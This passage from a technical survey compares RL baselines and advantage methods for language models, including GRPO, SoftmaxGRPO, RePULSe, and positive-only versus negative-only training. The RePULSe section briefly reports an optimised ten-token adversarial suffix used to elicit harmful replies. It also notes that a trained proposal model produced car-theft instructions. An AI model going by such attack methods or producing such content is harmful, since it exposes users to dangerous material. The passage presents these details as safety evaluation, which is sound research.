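| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.1 | +7.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.14, −1.00 |

The signs agree in every row. Within each column, the rows differ only by a factor, because the weights in a group add up to zero and there are only two reward levels. For 0/1 rewards, these methods therefore push the same outputs up and down in the same proportions, and differ only in how much weight they give each prompt.

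Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Hernandez and colleagues measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Under GRPO, 36.4 percent of the total gradient came from prompts that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent under SoftmaxGRPO.

With graded rewards, the methods can also differ within a group. For rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, SoftmaxGRPO with τ = 0.1 gives +2.86, −0.93, −0.93 and −1.00, so it penalises the middling outputs almost as much as the worst one. Hernandez and colleagues also show that with three or more reward levels, the average update from a finite group is generally not the gradient of any objective. In very large groups, the update again follows the gradient of an objective, the logarithm of the expected value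 of exp(R/τ).

### Measured differences

Hernandez and colleagues compared SoftmaxGRPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing only how the advantages are computed. They used groups of eight for GSM8K and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and groups of 16 for the mathematics benchmark DeepMath.

| Reward and task | GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, GSM8K | 73.5% | 75.8% |
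| Exact check, Countdown | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| Exact check, DeepMath | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Similarity to reference answer, GSM8K | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Similarity to reference answer, Countdown | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| Similarity to reference answer, DeepMath | 38.5% | 39.7% |

The scores have no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone. The 2.3-point difference with exact checks could be noise, and differences of about a point or less on the other tasks are too small to interpret without repeated runs. The 7-point gain with similarity rewards is less likely to be noise. These rewards are graded, so with them the two methods differ within groups as well as between prompts.

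Group size also made little difference at low temperature. On GSM8K with τ = 0.1, SoftmaxGRPO reached 75.4 percent with groups of four and 75.8 percent with groups of eight, a gap well within noise. At τ = 10, the scores fell to 31.7 and 52.5 percent. In theory this setting approaches the plain group mean, but it also shrinks the advantages about tenfold relative to the KL penalty, so the low scores are not evidence against the group mean.

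The differences are larger when successes are very rare. Tajwar and colleagues treated image classification as reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. REINFORCE with a standard baseline made little progress even with 1,024 samples per image. MaxRL improved steadily as group size increased and came close to ordinary supervised training. Both methods used the same kind of reward, and a better estimate of the mean couldn't have made up the difference, since the sample mean of 1,024 rewards is already accurate.

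Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with RLOO and GRPO. Since RLOO is equivalent to using the group mean, comparing it with GRPO mainly tests the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and the results were mixed. In text mazes with groups of 16, RLOO and GRPO both failed to learn reliably when the starting model almost never found a shortest path. With better starting models, GRPO began to learn before RLOO, though at first its success depended on the random seed. When models were trained to click on the right part of a screenshot, GRPO was less likely than RLOO to find a correct click when given many attempts. TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with a single attempt, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, TailRL needed only eight attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.

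The last task was to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was the speed-up if the rewritten program was correct and 0 otherwise, so copying the original earned 1. At the start, 74.4 percent of outputs were incorrect, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. The mean reward was therefore well below 1, which gave copying a clearly positive advantage. Over three seeds with groups of 16, RLOO and GRPO both learned to copy. The best of 1,024 outputs had an average speed-up of 0.96 with RLOO and 0.98 with GRPO, a negligible difference, compared with 7.7 with TailRL. TailRL also subtracts a group mean, but it avoided settling on copying because it first gives more credit to rare high rewards, which also led to more incorrect programs.

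## Training on deliberately sampled bad outputs: RePULSe

A baseline can give a negative weight only to outputs that are in the batch. Suppose a chat model gives a seriously harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 250 replies then contains such a reply in about one update out of 40, and the other 39 updates have no direct effect on such replies. Larger batches only partly help, because the expected change in an output's logit is proportional to the output's probability, as in the three-output model. The effect on bad replies therefore weakens as training makes them rarer.

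*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RePULSe for this case. RePULSe trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them.

### The loss

RePULSe defines a distribution of bad outputs by tilting the current policy towards low reward:

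σ(y) = π(y) · exp(−λR(y)) / Z_σ.

This is the reward-tilted target with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the starting model. The parameter λ sets how strongly σ is weighted toward low-reward outputs, and values between 5 and 30 generally worked best. With λ = 5, lowering an output's reward by one point multiplies its weight in σ by about 150.

For each prompt, the main model minimises

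L = −E_π[(R(y) − b) log π(y)] + α E_σ[log π(y)],

where the gradient acts only on log π(y). The first term is ordinary REINFORCE, with a leave-one-out baseline b. The second gives every output drawn from σ a weight of −α.

The probabilities in σ always add up to one, so the second term doesn't shrink as bad outputs become rarer. Its gradient is α∇log Z_σ. If σ simply kept all outputs below some reward threshold, Z_σ would be the total probability of a bad output, and the second term would lower the logarithm of that probability. Reducing the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then count as much as reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. MaxRL likewise uses the logarithm of the success probability.

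In theory, this loss can be optimised without a second model. Zhao and colleagues show that, for samples from the main model, the second term is equivalent to subtracting α · exp(−λR(y))/Z_σ from the reward. In the threshold version, if α = 0.1 and 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, the penalty for each bad output would be 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. Most batches would contain no penalised output, and occasionally one output would get a weight of about −1,000. Sampling from σ gives the same average update through small changes at every step.

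### Training the proposal model

There is no direct way to sample from σ, so a second language model, q, learns to approximate it. One round of training has four steps:

1. For each prompt, q generates a few outputs and the reward model scores them.
2. Each output gets the ratio π(y) · exp(−λR(y))/q(y), divided by the sum of these ratios over the group. This is the self-normalised importance sampling that BRAIn also uses.
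3. An update based on these fractions moves q closer to σ.
4. The same outputs and fractions provide an estimate of the second term of the loss, fresh outputs from the main model provide the first, and one update changes the main model.

If q produces a good reply alongside bad ones, the good reply gets a fraction close to zero and loses almost no probability. But the fractions always add up to one, so if every reply in the group is good, the update still lowers the probability of the least good of them.

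For step 3, RePULSe uses a contrastive method that Zhao et al. developed in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* for sampling from a chosen target distribution. The method minimises a forward KL divergence between σ and q, summed over every partial text. The earlier paper had already used its sampling technique to draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model.

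Zhao and colleagues also tried distributional policy gradients, the method behind GDC, which has the same average update as the contrastive method but only positive weights. They found that it could fail when all of q's outputs for a prompt were identical. If there are five copies of one output, each gets a weight of 1/5, and the update makes that output more probable whatever its reward. The contrastive method subtracts a second set of weights that also adds up to one, so each copy gets a weight of 1/5 − 1/5 = 0.

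The positive-only method did about as well on a toy problem but gave a worse trade-off in the larger experiments. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the second set of fractions works like a baseline, reducing variance and preventing the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described.

### Bad but not the worst

The second term of the loss originally had a baseline as well. Zhao and colleagues first applied REINFORCE to the outputs from σ and subtracted those outputs' own average reward, m = E_σ[R(y)]. The update direction was

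E_σ[(R(y) − m) ∇log π(y)].

Suppose σ produces two outputs, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.15, so the weights are +0.05 and −0.05. The update makes the first output more likely, even if the main model's usual reply has a reward of 1. In the experiments, the main model quickly learned to produce outputs with low reward, though not the lowest.

This is less likely with a group-mean baseline in ordinary training, because the group is sampled from the policy itself and usually includes typical outputs. Nearly all outputs sampled from σ are bad, so drawing more of them doesn't help. Because σ is proportional to π(y) · exp(−λR(y)), the update direction above is exactly the gradient of E_σ[R(y)], the mean reward among bad outputs. Following it makes bad outputs less bad on average but doesn't necessarily make them rarer.

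The ordinary term of the loss is too weak to prevent this when the outputs are rare. In the three-output model, the rewards are 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. If B and C each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an equal share of σ, and α = 0.1, then on average the ordinary term lowers B's log-probability by 0.00025 per update, and the extra term raises it by 0.0025, ten times as much. The two terms cancel only once B and C each have a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

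### A higher baseline adds gradient ascent

The obvious repair is a baseline b well above m, so that both bad outputs get negative weights. Zhao and colleagues show what this does by adding and subtracting b:

E_σ[(R − m) ∇log π] = E_σ[(R − b) ∇log π] + (b − m) E_σ[∇log π].

Rearranged, the update with the higher baseline is

E_σ[(R − b) ∇log π] = E_σ[(R − m) ∇log π] − (b − m) E_σ[∇log π].

The first part on the right is the original update. The second part lowers the log-probability of every output sampled from σ with the same weight, b − m. This is gradient ascent on −log π(y), the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. Because the samples come from σ rather than the policy, the second part doesn't average to zero, so the choice of baseline changes the average update.

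The probabilities from the first worked example, 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, make the effect easy to see. The main model's expected reward is then 0.83, and b − m = 0.83 − 0.15 = 0.68. For a batch of one B and one C and a step size of 1, the changes in log-probability are:

| Update | Weights of B and C | A, good | B, bad | C, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline m = 0.15 | +0.05, −0.05 | 0 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
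| Gradient ascent with strength 0.68 | −0.68, −0.68 | +0.163 | −0.653 | −0.653 |
| Baseline b = 0.83 | −0.63, −0.73 | +0.163 | −0.628 | −0.678 |

The first two rows add up to the third. Nearly all of the useful change comes from gradient ascent, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the original part and kept only gradient ascent, with strength α, as the second term in the final loss.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using the main model's expected reward for each prompt as the baseline, as in the last row. This removes the need to tune b and would avoid penalizing a good output that q happened to propose. In preliminary tests, it performed about the same as gradient ascent. They think this baseline adds little because the fractions from step 2 already protect good outputs.

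The two versions could still differ on harmless prompts. When one trained q was given a prompt about the health benefits of drinking water, its reply turned into a list of metals. On many such prompts, even the worst likely reply may be acceptable. The push shrinks with the expected-reward baseline as the gap between typical and worst replies narrows, but gradient ascent pushes equally hard regardless of the gap.

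The squeezing effect is useful here because the main model's likely outputs, which are mostly acceptable, tend to gain the probability that bad outputs lose. But the loss has no lower bound, so α has to stay small. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values reduced the average reward too much, and lower values did little to reduce bad outputs.

Unlikelihood training, an older alternative, multiplies the push on each token by p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.01 gets about a hundredth of the push it would get from gradient ascent. Zhao and colleagues expected this to work poorly on rare outputs and didn't test it.

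### Experiments

The toy problem used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Outputs were so short that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a list of swear words exactly, instead of estimating it from samples. All methods reached a similar average reward, but RePULSe made the listed words much less probable than the other methods did.

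The main experiments used larger models and 20,000 training prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful replies:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Batch | 50 prompts, 5 outputs each | 20 prompts, 4 outputs each |
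| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| An output counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, with REINFORCE, and with REINFORCE on a transformed reward that penalises low scores exponentially. They also compared it with a version that kept its extra loss term but drew the samples for that term from the main model instead of q. Because RePULSe also has to train q, the comparison methods got twice as many updates of the main model.

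The results for each method are shown as a frontier, made up of the settings that no other setting of that method beat on both average reward and the share of bad outputs. Because the average reward includes the KL penalty, the policy that maximises it still produces a few bad outputs, and making them any rarer unavoidably lowers the average reward.

In the first setting, RePULSe gave a better trade-off where bad outputs were already very rare, but not across the whole range. In the second, it improved the trade-off more generally. Its advantage was larger in both settings when the number of updates was equal. The conclusions were similar when the evaluation measured the average reward of the very worst outputs instead of how often bad outputs occurred.

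Very roughly 0.01 percent of outputs were bad in the first setting and 0.3 percent in the second, judging by the fractions Zhao and colleagues chose for this second measure. At 0.01 percent, the 50,000 test outputs for each seed contain only about five bad ones. The rates from a single run are therefore noisy, and small differences between methods are hard to establish even with ten runs.

The comparison that samples from the main model is the most informative about small batches, because both versions try to estimate the same extra term but draw their samples from different places. It is still an imperfect test. If 0.01 percent of the main model's outputs are bad, only about one in 2,000 groups of five contains a bad output. In the other groups the fractions still add up to one, so the extra term lowers the probability of ordinary replies. RePULSe's advantage over this version may come partly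 from avoiding those updates.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models on ten held-out prompts. The attack optimised a ten-token suffix for each prompt, and counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled replies fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though in the second setting mainly at higher values of α. With only ten prompts, each success changes a run's rate by ten percentage points.

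### Where the advantage may not hold

The comparison favours RePULSe if the main model is near the end of its training, when extra updates bring little benefit. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge within their budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat the other methods when all had the same number of updates, but it fell far behind when the others had twice as many. They expect RePULSe to win eventually with enough compute, but they haven't shown this at this scale.

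Larger models may also make q harder to train, because q has to keep finding new kinds of bad output as the main model changes and has little to learn from when the main model rarely fails. The exponential form of σ generally worked better than a threshold because it provides a signal even when failures are rare. If no output in a group falls below the threshold, q gets no signal, while the exponential form still gives the most weight to the outputs with the lowest rewards.

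The measured rates also depend on the reward model. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds low enough that most outputs below them were egregiously bad, and they accept that this misses other undesirable outputs. The proposal model q is itself a risk. For a prompt about stealing a friend's car, the trained Llama q gave instructions, while the main model refused. Zhao and colleagues warn that a more capable q could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it.

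## Mathematical reasoning trained on only correct or only incorrect answers

RePULSe needs a second model because seriously harmful replies are rare. With mathematics problems, ordinary batches contain plenty of wrong answers, and a program can check each final answer. Several research groups have used such problems to test the two halves of the update separately. They train a model only on its correct answers or only on its incorrect ones, then compare it with a model trained on both.

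In these experiments, a wrong answer has a weight of zero or less. Positive-only training therefore never directly raises the probability of a sampled wrong answer, and a group with only wrong answers produces no update. Positive-only training was riskier for the three-output model because its bad outputs had small positive weights. The experiments instead measure how much worse a model does when it learns only from correct answers or only from incorrect ones.

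### Negative-only training on MATH

Much of this work responds to an experiment by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 1,024 problems and was used for four updates. For positive-only training they dropped the incorrect answers from the batch, and for negative-only training they dropped the correct ones.

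The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved within 1, 16 or 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
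| Positive-only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

Training on only incorrect answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, within a point of PPO and GRPO, although it never directly increased the probability of a correct answer. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved as many problems as the untrained model. The model trained on only correct answers solved about 285 fewer of the 5,000 test problems, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. AIME and AMC are weaker evidence because they have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

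Such losses barely change single-answer accuracy (pass@1). If training lowers a model's success rate on one problem from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, pass@1 falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@256 falls from 92 to 23 percent.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues switched this "thinking mode" off. With thinking mode on, the model solves 94.5 percent of MATH problems in one attempt. With it off, negative-only training and GRPO brought the model to 94.0 and 93.9 percent, so both recovered an ability the model already had. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC. Zhu and colleagues conclude that positive-only training strengthens the model's most frequent current behavior, even when the model can do better.

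### Equal averages, different steps

The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Positive-only training weights each sample by R, and negative-only training weights it by R − 1. These are the same algorithm with constant baselines of 0 and 1, respectively, so with fresh samples both have the average update ∇p.

This holds for each output separately. When each output has its own logit, the formula for the implicit penalty of a large batch gives the same expected logit change under both methods, −ηp_j p, for an incorrect output with probability p_j.

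Positive-only training thus contains an implicit negative gradient on mistakes, as strong on average as the explicit one. The individual steps can still differ a great deal. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, a second correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. With a step size of 1, single draws change the log-probability of the rarer correct answer as follows:

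| Answer drawn | How often | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Rare correct | 0.1 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Average | | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Negative-only training slightly raises the probability of the rare correct answer on half of all draws and never lowers it. Positive-only training lowers it on four draws out of ten and offsets this with a large increase on one draw out of ten. With groups of eight draws, positive-only training lowers the rare answer's probability in the 43 percent of groups that contain the common correct answer but not the rare one. If the rare answer has probability 0.01 and the common one 0.49, this happens in 92 percent of groups. The rare answer may then become much less likely before the model ever draws it. The three-output model also lost probability on correct answers outside the sample. This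 could explain how negative-only training preserves pass@256 even though both methods have the same average update.

The protection is weaker if each mistake is improbable. Suppose five different wrong answers share the probability of 0.5. Penalising one of them lowers the log-probability of the rare correct answer by 0.02, because of the squeezing effect, and raises that of the common one by 0.28. This drop is still much smaller than under positive-only training, where each draw of the common answer now lowers the log-probability of the rare one by 0.28.

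### The explanation from token gradients

Zhu and colleagues explain their results through the gradient at each token. As in the squeezing effect, tokens that already have high probability gain most of the probability that a penalised token loses. If the sampled token's probability is near 1, its logit hardly changes. They expect this to protect grammar and basic knowledge, because wrong solutions also contain many ordinary, correct words. Learning on a problem also stops when the model no longer produces wrong answers to it.

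They contrast negative-only training with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied. The bonus lowers the logits of tokens that are more probable than is typical at that position and raises those of less probable ones, regardless of whether they are correct. It therefore penalises correct tokens that the model is confident in and promotes nonsensical ones. Negative-only training preserves the model's ranking of the alternative tokens.

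Training penalizes unlikely wrong tokens much more than the analysis suggests, because the two use different objectives. The analysis differentiates the token's probability π, which gives a push of π(1 − π) on the sampled token. The training loss divides π by its value when the model produced the sample, so the push on fresh samples is 1 − π. Both versions barely move tokens that already have high probability, but a wrong token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 in training, compared with about 0.01 in the analysis.

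### A weighted variant

Zhu and colleagues also tried a compromise called Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct answers a weight of +0.1 and incorrect answers a weight of −1. On MATH it reached 76.6 percent with one attempt and 96.7 percent with 256. The corresponding figures were 10.6 and 56.7 percent on AIME, and 62.0 and 97.5 percent on AMC.

The two weights equal 1.1 · (R − 0.91), so this is again a choice of constant baseline. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 has weights of 2 · (R − 0.5). The four methods therefore use baselines of 0, 0.5, 0.91 and 1. The published comparison shows that a baseline of 0.91 does well against PPO and GRPO, which differ from it in other ways, but it omits 0.5 and so can't show whether 0.91 is better than 0.5.

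### The case for positive-only training

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training on only correct answers performs nearly as well as the standard methods. They tested RAFT, which is rejection sampling fine-tuning, and RAFT++, which adds the usual clipping and importance weights for samples from a slightly older version of the model. Neither needs a second network or an explicit baseline.

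They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from a collection of about 860,000. Each batch held four answers to each of 1,024 problems and provided two updates. The table shows single-answer accuracy, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| RAFT | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | 52.5% | 27.5% |
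| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| PPO | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 53.9% | 29.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 95 percent of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 88 percent on the Llama model, and it did slightly better than PPO on both. On Llama it beat REINFORCE by about four points, even though REINFORCE also used the incorrect answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the final answer may be too coarse a test for negative samples, since a wrong solution can contain many good steps.

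RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations. Its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then, entropy had fallen much further under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety. They measured only single-answer accuracy, so their results can't show whether RAFT also reduced pass@k.

### Groups without a correct answer

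With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, every answer in a group of four failures gets a weight of −1. Xiong and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, training on such groups significantly hurt performance. They attribute GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE largely to subtracting the group mean, which gives these answers zero weight. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

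Such groups were probably common. If the training problems were as hard for the Llama model as the test problems, it solved them about 14 percent of the time at the start, and at least 55 percent of groups of four contained no correct answer.

The average update from these groups still points in the right direction. On a problem with a 1 percent success rate, groups of four answers that are all wrong contribute almost half of the total average update. The harm must come from something the average leaves out, such as noise, the age of the samples, or individual steps where the squeezing effect makes other mistakes more likely.

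Xiong and colleagues propose a method called Reinforce-Rej, which drops both the groups with no correct answer and those with no incorrect one. For groups of G answers, its average update is

[2 − (1 − p)^(G−1) − p^(G−1)] ∇p.

The factor in brackets would be 2 without filtering. With filtering and groups of four, it is 1.75 at a success rate of 50 percent and 1.03 at 1 or 99 percent. Filtering removes at most half of the average update on any problem, and every remaining group has both good and bad answers to compare. Reinforce-Rej reached accuracy comparable to GRPO's and moved less far from the starting model relative to its improvement.

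These findings don't rule out learning from failed groups. LENS, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, gained accuracy from them, but its weights add up to zero within each group, unlike the cruder approach of penalising every answer equally.

### Where the starting model is weak

In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, the question was whether negative-only training works outside mathematics with Qwen models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics or on logic puzzles. The method with both signs was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups in which all answers earn the same reward. Single-answer accuracy on MATH500, a subset of the MATH test problems, and on the puzzle set SynLogic was:

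| Model and test | None | Both signs | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

On the puzzles, negative-only training produced no improvement, while positive-only training produced more than half of the improvement from training on both signs. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works if the starting model is already good at the task. But they class Llama as weak at mathematics, and negative-only training on mathematics worked about as well for Llama as positive-only training.

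The way they removed one sign may explain both results. They masked the correct or the incorrect answers and left the rest of DAPO unchanged, which suggests that the advantages still came from the whole group. A correct answer then has an advantage of about 1 − p and an incorrect one about −p, before division by the standard deviation. Splitting the average update by sign gives

E[R(1 − p)∇log π] = (1 − p)∇p for correct answers,

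E[−(1 − R)p∇log π] = p∇p for incorrect answers.

At a success rate of 1.5 percent, masking the correct answers removes 98.5 percent of the average update. At Llama's success rate of 32.5 percent on MATH500, correct and incorrect answers each still contribute a substantial share of the update. In the MATH experiment, where the weights were constant, masking did not shrink the average update in this way.

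### Noise and the success rate

The optimiser Adam rescales small gradients, so the size of an update may matter less than its noise. The noise also depends on the success rate. Scale each method so that its average update is ∇p, and assume that the length of an output's score vector is unrelated to its reward. For a constant baseline b, the noise is then roughly proportional to the mean squared weight, p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²:

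| Training | Baseline | p = 1.5% | p = 14% | p = 63% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| REINFORCE, +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Negative-only | 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Exact success rate as baseline | p | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

At a success rate of 1.5 percent, roughly the starting rate on the logic puzzles, negative-only training needs about 66 times as many samples as positive-only training for an equally precise update. The ratio is the same when advantages are computed from the group mean. At 63 percent, the starting rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, positive-only training is noisier.

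The calculation also fits the RAFT results. Positive-only training is less noisy than REINFORCE when the success rate is below 25 percent. The Llama model started at 14 percent, and RAFT++ clearly beat REINFORCE. The Qwen model started close to 25 percent and rose well above it, and REINFORCE finished slightly ahead. RAFT++'s early lead over GRPO is harder to explain this way, because a group-mean baseline in groups of four has about the same noise as positive-only training at these starting rates.

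Noise also can't explain the differences in pass@256. At a success rate of 63 percent, GRPO should be less noisy than negative-only training, yet it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. GRPO still gives positive weight to common correct answers, which can make rare correct answers less likely.

### Models on which either sign alone fails

Training on one sign may not be enough even when the starting model is strong. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using DAPO to train on both signs. They trained for 300 steps, with 16 updates per training batch.

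Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only correct or only incorrect answers improved it, though less than training on both. Training on only incorrect answers roughly matched DAPO on pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already been trained on long solutions from a stronger model, and training it on either kind of answer alone made its reasoning progressively worse. The model trained on only incorrect answers earned less reward on its training problems than the model trained on only correct answers, but did better on the validation problems.

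Under positive-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base's solutions became shorter until it gave only a final answer without working. A guess gets full reward if it happens to be right, so training can reinforce guessing even though failures have zero weight. Under negative-only training, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that the constant penalties moved probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

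The number of updates per batch may account for part of the difference from the results on MATH. By the sixteenth update, the model has changed noticeably since it generated the samples, so the average effect of a constant baseline may no longer be zero. The length of training probably matters too. Zhu and colleagues observed that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of updates with negative-only training, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE in their runs.

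### What each sign does to entropy

All four studies found that entropy stays higher when the update includes incorrect answers, or falls faster without them. The usual explanation, which is only partly true for single tokens, is that positive weights sharpen the distribution and negative weights flatten it.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. To first order, penalising the first token raises entropy by 0.13, while penalising the second lowers it by 0.19 and penalising the third lowers it by 0.24, because most of the removed probability goes to the most likely token. If the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities and each draw receives the same penalty, these changes average to zero. Rewarding a token has the opposite effect to penalising it.

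Tang and colleagues saw this pattern in training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied the advantages of the most or least probable 20 percent of tokens by 0.2 or 5, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Stronger weights had the following effects:

| Tokens | In correct answers | In incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises |
| Least probable | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

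The average update is the same for baselines of 0 and 1, so something else must cause the difference in entropy between positive-only and negative-only training. Clipping may be one cause. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops receiving its reward once its probability is 20 percent above its value at sampling. A token sampled at probability 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but a token sampled at 0.9 can never reach it. Clipping therefore removes some of the rewards that would have raised entropy and keeps those that lower it. With negative weights, clipping stops the penalty once a token's probability has fallen by 20 percent. Rare tokens tend to reach this limit sooner, so clipping removes penalties that would have lowered entropy.

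Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis still holds with clipping because clipping preserves the direction of each update. This is true of a single token, but the total update changes if clipping zeroes the gradients of rare tokens more often than those of common ones. Clipping clearly had an effect in the RAFT experiments, where adding importance weights without it gave worse results than plain RAFT.

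High entropy also has no value in itself. Wu and colleagues found that negative-only training kept entropy high on logic puzzles, but accuracy was poor. Tang and colleagues counted the short word sequences in a model's answers that had never appeared earlier in training, and negative-only training produced the most. They interpret this as the discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also raise the count. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that its Llama models gave more varied solutions than its Qwen models but generalised less well, because their reasoning often failed to support their final answers.

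### When both signs give the same result

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found similar results for baselines of 0, 1 and the group mean in the experiment closest to the conditions of the theory. The experiment used science questions, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and drew new samples after every update, so clipping had no effect. The baselines gave similar results with both 8 and 1,024 different training questions.

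The experiment also dropped GRPO's division by the length of the answer, which would have made the average updates differ. If T is the number of tokens in an answer, dividing each weight by T gives positive-only training an extra term relative to negative-only training:

E[(1/T)∇log π] = ∇E[1/T].

This term favours short answers. The loss Zhu and colleagues describe includes the division, so their two methods may have had slightly different average updates.

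The choice of questions also helped. The training set drew as evenly as possible on questions the model had solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts, so the average success rate began near 50 percent. At that rate, positive-only and negative-only training are equally noisy.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Training problems | Problems × answers per batch | Updates per batch | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
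| Zhu and colleagues | MATH | 1,024 × 8 | 4 | Pass@1 to pass@256 | Negative-only ahead with many attempts |
| Xiong and colleagues | Numina-Math | 1,024 × 4 | 2 | Single-answer accuracy | Positive-only close to GRPO |
| Tang and colleagues | DAPO-Math | 512 × 8 | 16 | Single-answer accuracy, pass@32 | Both signs together best |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics or logic puzzles | 128 problems | 2 | Single-answer accuracy | Similar on mathematics, positive-only ahead on puzzles |
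| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Science | 64 × 8 | 1 | Single-answer accuracy | Little difference |

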